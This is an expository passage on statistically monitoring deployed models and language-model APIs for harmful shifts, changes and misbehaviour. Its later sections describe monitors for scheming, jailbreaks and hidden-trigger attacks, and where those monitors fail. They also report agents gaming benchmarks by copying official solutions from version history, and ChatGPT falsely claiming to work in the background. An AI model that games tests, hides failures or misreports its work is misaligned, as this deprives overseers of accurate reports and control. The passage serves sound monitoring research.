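A conformal test martingale can fail to distinguish harmful shifts from mostly harmless ones, even when its score uses the correct answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with a simulated classifier for two overlapping classes, one of which made up 25% of the original data. In one experiment, the share of that class slowly rose from 10% to 45%, which did little harm. In another, it rose from 50% to 85%, and the error rate became much higher than on the original data. The martingales behaved similarly in both experiments. They reliably detected only a sharp rise from 10% to 90%.

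The martingales also failed to react when the class made up 75% of cases from the start. The classifier was already doing badly, but nothing changed after monitoring began, so each case looked like the ones before it. Even when 100 normal cases came first, only a small fraction of the martingales detected the shift. A fixed reference sample would help, but would not separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

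WATCH can still raise an alarm when a model hasn't become less accurate. It adapts to some covariate shifts without raising an alarm, but it bets on high p-values as well as low ones. If a new treatment made patients' outcomes easier to predict, the main martingale could raise an alarm even though the model had become more accurate.

### Tracking the error rate with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose to test the error rate itself. Their method uses a *confidence sequence*, a range that is recalculated as data arrive and has, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true value at every moment. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance only at a single moment chosen in advance. Their alarm fires when

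lower limit on the error rate in deployment > upper limit on the reference error rate + tolerance

Suppose the model made 100 mistakes on 1,000 reference patients, and the hospital tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm and splits it equally between the two limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 14.3% on the reference error rate. The hospital therefore raises the alarm when the lower limit on the deployment error rate exceeds 19.3%. If 30% of predictions are now wrong, the lower limit from the simplest confidence sequence in the paper passes 19.3% after about 240 patients. An ordinary lower limit would pass it after about 160, but would be reliable only if the hospital had decided beforehand to check only once, after that many patients. Confidence sequences that account for how much the errors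 vary usually need fewer patients.

The method assumes that cases are independent and that the loss, a measure of each mistake, has a fixed maximum. It makes no assumption about the kind of shift. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or moved the digits within the frame. Of the three changes, only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, although to people it looks like the least serious. In a similar test with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest was consistently harmful.

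The alarm tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a recent failure. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 1,000 patients, another 333 must arrive before the average reaches 15%. If it jumps after 10,000 patients, another 3,333 must arrive. The hospital can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every case, but then it has a guarantee only on the average run length, which is the average number of cases before a false alarm. If each test has a chance δ of ever firing falsely, the average run length is at least 1/δ. A δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 cases, so δ has to be far smaller.

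Prinster and colleagues compared the speed of the two approaches on concept shifts. All the methods used labels, and each had at most a 1% chance of ever firing falsely. The table shows the average number of cases between the change and the alarm, using ordinary prediction sets for the error tracker:

| Dataset | WATCH | Standard conformal test martingale | Error tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 475 |
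| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 608 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 813 |

Error tracking is slower partly because it requires evidence that the error rate has risen, while a martingale requires only evidence that something has changed. The difference in speed mostly disappeared when the researchers compared versions with an average run length of 20,000. The martingale took 102, 156 and 143 cases on the three datasets, and error tracking took 111, 157 and 188.

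### Replacing labels with estimated errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt this approach for models whose labels never arrive. They use labeled data from before release to train a second model, the error estimator, to predict how wrong the monitored model will be on each input. Their method only needs the estimator to separate inputs with high errors from the rest, which is easier than predicting each error accurately. Averaging the estimator's predictions would be risky because they are usually inaccurate.

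The method has three steps:

1. On reference cases that the estimator did not train on, choose a cutoff for what counts as a high error and another for the estimated error above which a case is flagged. The cutoffs should catch as many high errors as possible while keeping false flags below a set share, such as 20% of all flags.
2. In deployment, count the share of cases that the estimator flags, and subtract the share of false flags in the reference data.
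3. Raise an alarm if a lower limit on the result exceeds an upper limit on the share of correct flags in the reference data, plus a tolerance.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference cases have high errors, and the estimator flags 75 of them along with 15 others. In deployment, it flags 200 of 1,000 cases. If no more than 15 of these flags are false, at least 185 cases have high errors, compared with 75 correct flags in the reference data. The alarm fires if this difference exceeds the tolerance and the statistical margins, which come from a confidence sequence for the new data and ordinary limits for the reference data. A more cautious version compares the 185 with all 100 high-error reference cases.

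The limit on false alarms assumes that false flags do not become more common after deployment. If a hospital begins to admit patients who look difficult but whom the model judges correctly, flags will increase even though the model makes no more errors. In tests with artificial shifts, the share of flags that were false almost always stayed below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures. Like other label-free alarms, this one misses cases where the correct answers change but the inputs do not.

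Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of artificial shifts in data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health by removing certain groups from the training data and gradually bringing them back in deployment. Their alarm had a power of 0.83 and a false discovery proportion (the share of alarms that were false) of 0.11. An alarm that averaged the estimated errors had a power of 0.67 and a false discovery proportion of 0.41. These results look better than they are because each alarm was judged by its own definition of harm, in which a shift was harmful if the same test would have fired when given the true errors. The figures therefore measure how well estimated errors can replace true ones in the test, not how many real increases in error the test detects.

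In an experiment with US census data, researchers trained a model for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 2014, then applied it to other states and later years. They counted a shift as harmful if the model's actual error rate rose at all. The alarm had a power of only 0.48, so it missed about half of the harmful shifts, although some of these may have been very small. Only 1.9% of its alarms were false, and they came an average of 427 cases after the change. Averaging the estimated errors detected almost none of the harmful shifts, with a power of 0.01.

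A hospital could therefore take an alarm from this method quite seriously if its patients changed in similar ways, but it should not be reassured if there is no alarm.

### Adding a few true labels

If the hospital can get even a few correct answers, it can avoid the assumption about false flags. *Prediction-powered risk monitoring*, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, has another model label most of the cases and uses a few true labels to correct the result:

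estimated error = error according to model-made labels on unlabeled cases + (true error − error according to model-made labels) on labeled cases

Suppose the model-made labels imply an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabeled patients. On 100 patients with known outcomes, they imply 14%, while the true error rate is 20%. The model-made labels therefore understate the error rate by 6 points, and adding those points to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 18%. The correction works even if the labeling model shares many of the monitored model's mistakes, because the true labels reveal them.

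The alarm rule is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's, but it uses these estimates instead of error rates from labels alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that it limits false alarms however bad the model-made labels are. Poor model-made labels make the estimate less precise and can delay the alarm, so the method uses past data to adjust how much weight it gives them. But the cases with true labels must be representative of all current cases. If a hospital learned outcomes only for patients who came back for a checkup, the correction could be wrong for the others.

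In the experiments, each step provided one labeled case and 15 unlabeled ones, and the total allowed chance of a false alarm was 25%, which is high for a hospital. When the researchers gradually added noise to photographs, the average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The new alarm fired at about step 760, compared with 800 for the version that used only the labeled cases. A monitor that used no labels did not fire during the experiment.

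They also monitored a small language model as it began to receive harder questions. Its average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm fired at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only the labeled cases. The quality of the labeling model made a larger difference. With adaptive weights, the alarm fired at step 509 on average when a 3-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did.

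The extra cases outnumbered the labeled ones 15 to 1 but shortened the delay by only 12% to 20% in the main comparisons. Most of the protection came from the single true label at each step. A hospital with a fixed budget may gain more from following up additional patients than from finding a better labeling model.

### When the judge changes

Companies that monitor language models often use a stronger model as a judge and treat its verdicts as true labels. If the judge's developer updates it, the scores may fall even though the product is as good as before. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and have the judge rescore them at regular intervals. The product can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed.

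One betting test monitors this gap while another monitors the product. If only the product test fires, the fault is in the product. If both fire, Li's rule attributes the alarms to the judge, unless the test on the fixed answers fires much later than the product test. The rule can therefore miss a real fault in the product that appears at about the same time as a change in the judge.

When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. Telling the judge to be stricter was harder to diagnose because it also lowered the product's scores, but the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The method has to check the fixed answers often enough to detect a change in the judge before the judge's scores trigger a false alarm about the product.

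## Detecting changed or unusual behavior in language models and agents

A company that builds a product on another firm's language model usually reaches it through an *API*, a connection that carries prompts to the model and answers back. The provider may change the model without notice, for example by compressing it to save money, moving it to other processors or editing its hidden instructions. Customers can test for such changes without labels by comparing the model's current answers with its earlier ones.

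### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the server picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes:

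1. Send the same short prompt, the single letter "x", several times and ask for one token in reply.
2. Average the log probability of each token that appears in the returned lists. If a list lacks a token, use the lowest value in that list.
3. Repeat this later, and calculate the average absolute difference between the old and new averages.
4. Compare this difference with those from random splits of the pooled replies, as in the kernel two-sample test, to get a p-value.

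If *āᵢ* is the earlier average for token *i*, *b̄ᵢ* the later one and *n* the number of tokens, the signal is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*āᵢ* − *b̄ᵢ*|

Suppose the log probabilities of three tokens average −0.9, −1.6 and −2.3 in one week and −1.0, −1.4 and −2.6 in the next. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so *S* is 0.2. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.3%. The random splits are needed because log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic.

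A single letter is enough because further training or compression usually alters all of a model's weights, which also affects its answers to unrelated prompts. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. Their method separated altered models from originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. It could often detect a single step of further training on one conversation. At GPT-4.1's prices, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, while asking all the algebra questions every hour costs $332.

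The main obstacle is access. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. (An *endpoint* is one model as served by one provider.)

### A survey of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They reported a change if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The first condition excludes small shifts, and the second avoids false alarms on endpoints that always fluctuate a lot.

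This rule is far less sensitive than the laboratory test. An *S* of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7. Because the rule compares neighboring days, it could also miss a change that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks.

The survey still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be especially stable. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider has confirmed any of the 37. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Nobody knows how many of the 37 are false alarms or how many real changes the survey missed.

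### A test that needs only the answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for endpoints that return only text, as most do. At temperature 0, a model always gives its most probable token, so the same prompt normally gets the same answer, and small changes to the model rarely affect it. The exceptions are *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most probable. Rounding and the other requests in the batch determine which of the two the model gives, so repeating the prompt produces both answers. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and one of the answers then stops appearing.

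If the scores of the two tokens differ by *d* and the temperature is τ, the first token has a probability of

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/τ))

In an exact tie, *d* is 0 and *p* is 50% at any temperature. If a change to the model raises *d* to 0.01, *p* rises only to 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. If the first token was already far ahead, *p* was nearly 100% at the low temperature and stays there. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature falls toward zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for border inputs and shrinks to zero for all other inputs.

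To find border inputs, the researchers sent one-token prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one for 73% of 131 endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts. They then recorded 50 answers to each of five border inputs. At every later check, they sent each of the five three times and measured how much the mix of answers had changed.

On altered open-weight models, this test reached an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier test that used only the models' answers reached 0.88 and cost $67. Log-probability tracking is even cheaper where it is available, but at one request an hour, each comparison needs many hours of replies.

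With only three answers per prompt, two equally likely tokens will produce three identical answers a quarter of the time (2 × 1/8), even if nothing has changed. In a live trial that checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, the researchers therefore counted a change only if the average distance stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This rule delays the alarm by several days. The trial flagged eight endpoints, and a public changelog directly confirms one of the changes. On January 29, the provider Together AI began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion.

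### Why a change is not yet a harm

Neither test measures the quality of answers, and the larger Mistral model may well have given most customers better ones. Nor can either test distinguish a new model from new processors. A test that can detect one step of training will also detect many changes that no customer would notice. At one endpoint in the 2025 survey, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the provider turned the model's output into text.

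An alarm from such a test is a good reason to run a more expensive one. For example, if lawyers have already checked a model's answers about 1,000 companies, the user can ask the model the same questions again and count its mistakes.

These tests also miss harm caused by changes outside the model. If companies start to file their accounts in a new format, the model may misread them while its reply to "x" stays the same. A product can also get worse even if its model hasn't changed. Anthropic reports that none of the three changes that harmed Claude Code in spring 2026 affected its API, so neither test would have detected them through the API.

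### Three faults in Claude

In August 2025, answers from several Claude models got worse, and Anthropic took weeks to find out why. Its report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), describes three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic mistakenly sent about 0.8% of ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers it was preparing for a version of the model that could read a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made this error much more common. It peaked on August 31, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misdirected message. Customers who used the model through Google's cloud service were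 almost unaffected.

The second fault began on August 25, when a configuration error on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third came from new code for choosing the next token, released the same day. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made this method drop the most probable one. An older workaround had concealed the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The fault depended on irrelevant details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

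Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the production systems, where the misdirected requests would have shown up. Users' complaints revealed the problem, but they were hard to interpret because the three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

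Engineers fixed the second fault on September 2 and the routing error on September 4, though some corrections took until September 18 to reach every platform. Anthropic did not add Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), until September 12.

Regular test prompts might not have done much better. In early August, a customer who sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. Even at the peak, the average log probabilities would have moved by only 16% of the difference between the right and wrong servers. To push *S* above 1.0, the wrong servers would have needed to change a typical token's probability about 500-fold. The third fault may not have affected the reported probabilities, because it arose when the servers chose a token. The second fault was the easiest to detect without labels, since a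 program can look for Thai characters in English answers. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters.

Anthropic also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous evaluation of its production systems. Its tests still failed to catch problems in Claude Code the following spring. According to Anthropic, the bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Weeks of testing found no problem with the instruction to be brief. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says users' reports ultimately allowed it to identify the faults.

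### Conversations unlike the training data

Many providers flag unsafe conversations with a *guard model*, a classifier trained on labeled examples. It may miss kinds of failure that were absent from those examples. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combine a guard model with detectors that learn only from safe conversations and flag anything unlike them.

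To test this, they trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They then measured how many conversations with those failures each monitor flagged. Two added detectors worked best:

- *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. The researchers first trained the model on safe conversations, so it should find unfamiliar ones harder to predict.
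- *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the guard model's activations for a new conversation are from their average over safe ones.

If *z* stands for the new activations, and μ and Σ for the average and covariance of the safe ones, the distance is

*D* = √[(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)]

The covariance lets the detector recognize unusual combinations. A patient who is 190 cm tall and weighs 55 kg is unusual, even though many patients are that tall and many are that light.

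The final score is the guard model's score plus λ times the detector's. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations would trigger it. The table shows the share of conversations flagged by monitors based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Failure absent from training | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
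|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and were nearly useless for the last three failures. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity works when many tokens are unusual, as in a flattering answer. A lie about a failed tool may be only one sentence, and averaging over the whole conversation hides it. Using five guard models instead of one didn't help either, because their scores were too similar.

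The false-alarm rate of 1% applied only to conversations like those used to set the threshold. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6%, and the monitor still detected as many real failures. This fix needs little data, but someone first has to review the alarms and recognize that the flagged conversations are harmless, and another unfamiliar language could cause the same problem. Perplexity alone seems a better compromise here, because it provided more than half of the average improvement and flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations.

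### Unusual activations

Activations can also reveal unusual behavior without a guard model. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compares detectors given no examples of unsafe text with a probe trained on labeled examples. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, the better label-free detectors had AUROCs about 0.04 to 0.08 lower than the probe's. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.893 on these models. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, every label-free detector scored below 0.80, probably because a small model's activations contain less of the necessary information.

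*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how activations change from one layer to the next with how they normally change. With this detector in place, hidden-trigger attacks on Llama-3-8B still succeeded 9.4% of the time on average, compared with 5.6% for the best classifier trained on examples of other attacks. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead train a public model to imitate a suspect model's activations on harmless text, so that hidden behavior appears as a difference between the two models.

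In the first two comparisons, working without labeled examples reduced accuracy surprisingly little. But all of these methods require access to the model's internals, which most API customers don't have.

### Comparing groups of agents

*Agents* are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as running a command or editing a file. Their misbehavior can look routine. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair software, some agents read the project's change history and copied the official solution from it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which did not flag it as suspicious until they gave it a report explaining the trick.

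Their tool, Hodoscope, does not judge any action. It shows human reviewers what one group of agents does more often than others. The groups may be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different kinds of task. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the record of each agent's work into single actions.
2. Have a language model summarize each action and its apparent purpose in two short lines, leaving out names that belong to one project.
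3. Turn each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use these to place the actions on a two-dimensional map with similar ones close together.
4. For each group, calculate how densely its actions fill each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
5. Have a person read a few actions from the areas where the difference is largest.

Hodoscope can also rank a group's actions for reviewers who prefer a fixed order. It multiplies this difference by each action's distance to the nearest action already chosen, so that the list does not fill up with near-copies.

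The tool led the researchers to a previously unknown fault in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code. The benchmark's designers had left the original code in the version history, and a cluster of MiniMax-M2.5's actions showed the model copying it. After the designers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks, so a 12.5-point drop may be only two tasks.

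Zhong and colleagues also tested the tool on two known problems. One was the iQuest agent's copying on SWE-bench. The other was ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The table shows how far down the list of actions to review the first confirmed case of misbehavior appeared, on average.

| Test | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
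| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |

Hodoscope reduced the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. However, comparing groups, the tool's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, looking for dense clusters within one group worked almost as well. The researchers also measured positions only within the misbehaving group, so a reviewer who did not know which group that was would have to read more.

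All three tests used benchmark runs, so they do not show how well the tool works on live traffic. If every group misbehaves equally often, comparing the groups will not reveal the misbehavior. A single terrible action by one agent may not form a visible cluster. Many clusters will be harmless, because models normally behave differently from one another.

Reviewers can use what they find to improve an automatic judge, but this can also make the judge worse. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the judge's instructions, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68, but the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini detected at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that this stronger model focused too narrowly on the cheating shown in the examples.

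### Users' reactions

Since complaints revealed both of Anthropic's episodes, it makes sense to look for users' reactions systematically. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. A reasoning model searches for conversations where the user's mood worsens. It then checks whether something ChatGPT did could explain the change, quotes the evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7. OpenAI groups the results to find common problems.

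In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT, without asking what the user meant, wrote one that deleted entire rows. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. The method can also find failures that users don't notice. But in the Excel case, the signal came only after the user had lost the data.

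Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The usefulness of this signal depends on how common violations are, which Sheahan does not report. If 1% of other conversations contain a violation, about 2% of those in which the mood got worse do, and a reviewer would have to read about 50 of them to find one. If 20% of other conversations contain a violation, the reviewer would find one in about two of every five.

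On a test set with severity labels from human experts, newer models were more accurate judges, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. But even with a better judge, a search that starts from users' worsening moods is likely to miss harm that users enjoy. Extreme flattery, for example, may leave a user happier than an honest answer would.

### Drift within a conversation

Users may also fail to notice that a long conversation has gone wrong, because the answers still sound sensible. For example, if a model tracking a warehouse's stock records 14 crates instead of 40, its later answers can all follow logically from the wrong number.

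Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should treat such a conversation as one connected process rather than as separate questions and answers, and raise an alarm when a score calculated from it settles into a new pattern. One experiment shows that this is difficult within a single conversation.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models on 30 conversations each, of 100 turns. At every turn, the user reported events such as deliveries to a warehouse and asked a question with an exact answer. When the models saw the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth, even when the questions did not get harder. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current stock, accuracy after the twentieth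 turn was 65% to 71%.

The label-free signals hardly reflected this collapse. For GPT-4o-mini, a score for logical coherence fell from 0.54 to 0.47. The similarity of repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so the answers became more alike as they became less accurate. Agreement on the final answer, which is related to semantic entropy, fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had collapsed. The decline began at the first turn, so there was no earlier period to use as reference data.

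Şenol then tested an easier case. The models received the correct summaries, and the questions became harder partway through 18 of the 30 conversations. The detectors' rules came from tests on GPT-4o-mini and stayed the same for the other two models:

| Detector | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (needs labels), changes detected | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Coherence (label-free), changes detected | 11 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
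| Coherence (label-free), alarms in stable conversations | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The coherence detector was close to useless on Llama, where it raised false alarms in half of the stable conversations. On Gemma, it raised them in a quarter. A later version with a fixed reference period raised at most one false alarm per model, but it detected only 5 to 8 of the 18 changes. The models were older and smaller than the best available, and the tasks were narrow, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

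Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains too little data. Suppose a monitor knows whether each answer is right and averages the last *W* answers from each of *m* conversations. If accuracy falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the smallest drop it can detect reliably is about

*p*₀ − *p*₁ = (1.64 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √(*mW*)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are √(*p*(1 − *p*)) before and after the drop. This assumes independent answers, a false-alarm rate of 5% for a single check and power of 80%. With an initial accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 answers, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for eighteen. Checking at every turn requires a stricter threshold, which raises these figures to 38, 15 and 9 points. The changes in the experiment were between 10 and 30 points.

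Combining conversations is promising for an operator who has many similar ones. When Şenol combined six at a time, a detector that used the correct answers found every kind of scheduled change on both Llama and Gemma. But he had only two stable groups per model to test for false alarms, and one of the four groups triggered a false alarm. Even if neither group for a model triggers an alarm, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below 78%.

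## The cost of false alarms and the choice of threshold

When failures are rare, almost all of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it seldom flags a good output. Suppose a language model produces a million outputs a day, ten of them bad, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad outputs and 1% of the rest. The monitor then raises nine true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the company has to pay 42 full-time reviewers to find nine bad outputs.

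The *precision* of an alarm is the share of its alarms that are true. If *b* is the share of outputs that are bad (the *base rate*), *s* the alarm's power and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

precision = *bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Suppose a monitor checks a million outputs a day, ten of which are bad, and it catches 90% of the bad outputs but also fires on 1% of the good ones. It would raise nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only 0.09% of its alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could fire on only nine good outputs a day, or about one in 110,000. Running a second check with the same error rates on the original alarms would leave eight true alarms and 100 false ones, but only if the two checks made unrelated mistakes. A good output odd enough to trigger the first monitor will often trigger the second as well.

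*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson and says that it still explains much of the trouble with security alerts two decades later. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues study the network monitor at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day from 2018 to 2022 for a security team of nine. They could connect only 0.01% of the alerts with successful attacks, and the alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in those years. At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and 49% were *benign triggers*, in which the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate reason. Harmless distribution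 shifts cause the same kind of false alarm in label-free monitoring.

### Alarms about batches

Most of the alarms in earlier sections are based on a batch of cases instead of a single output, but at the usual thresholds they are no more precise than single-output alarms. A test that runs every hour with a false-alarm rate of 5% raises about 438 false alarms a year (8,760 × 0.05), while the model may have only one or two harmful changes in that time.

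But a batch alarm can use a much stricter threshold than a monitor that checks each output once, because a harmful change usually lasts, so a later hourly test can catch it if the first one misses it. The table assumes that the hourly tests are independent, that the signal follows a bell curve, and that a harmful change raises the signal's average by two standard deviations.

| Threshold (standard deviations above normal) | False alarms per year | Average run length | Power per hour | Average delay |
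|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 438 | 20 hours | 64% | 1.6 hours |
| 2.33 | 88 | 100 hours | 37% | 2.7 hours |
| 3.09 | 9 | 6 weeks | 14% | 7 hours |
| 3.72 | 0.9 | 14 months | 4% | 23 hours |

The average run length, in hours, is one divided by the hourly false-alarm rate. Moving from the first row to the last removes 499 of every 500 false alarms but delays detection by about 22 hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the model can do in that time. Even with an average run length of six weeks, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first four and a half days.

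Testing each hour separately wastes evidence, because ten hours in a row slightly above normal count for nothing. The *CUSUM chart*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. If *z* is the latest signal in standard deviations above normal, the rule for this example is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − 1)

and the alarm fires when *S* reaches a limit. Subtracting 1, half the expected rise, keeps the total near zero while nothing changes. With the limit set for the same average run length of 14 months, the average delay falls from 23 hours to between 4 and 5. Dolin and colleagues mention that researchers have already used CUSUM charts to track the inputs of medical AI. The betting tests described earlier accumulate evidence in a similar way.

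Some operators wait for several flags in a row before sounding an alarm. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tried this with probes that check a language model's answer token by token. Requiring 16 or 64 consecutive flags allowed a lower threshold at the same 5% false-alarm rate, but the first alarm came no earlier because it could not fire until the last of those flags.

Even when most of a monitor's flags on single outputs are false alarms, the total number of flags can still reveal a failure. In the opening example, a normal day produces about 10,000 flags, with a standard deviation of 100 if outputs are independent. If the number of bad outputs jumps from 10 to 1,000, the count rises by about 880, almost nine standard deviations, and the company can raise an alarm without reading any outputs. If it rises only to 100, the count grows by about 80, which is less than one standard deviation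 and too small to stand out from normal variation. The count can also rise because good outputs have become more unusual.

A threshold that gives the right false-alarm rate at release may give a different rate later. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) studied monitors that predict when a robot will fail at its task. With a fixed threshold, the share of successful attempts that triggered an alarm ranged from 8% to 23% across sets of tasks. Updating the threshold as the robot worked kept that share between 8% and 9%, though it still rose to between 19% and 37% when several things changed at once. The update has to leave out failures, or the threshold adapts to them too. When every attempt adjusted the threshold, false alarms almost vanished, but the share of failing attempts that the monitor flagged fell from 94% to 29%.

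### Many monitors at once

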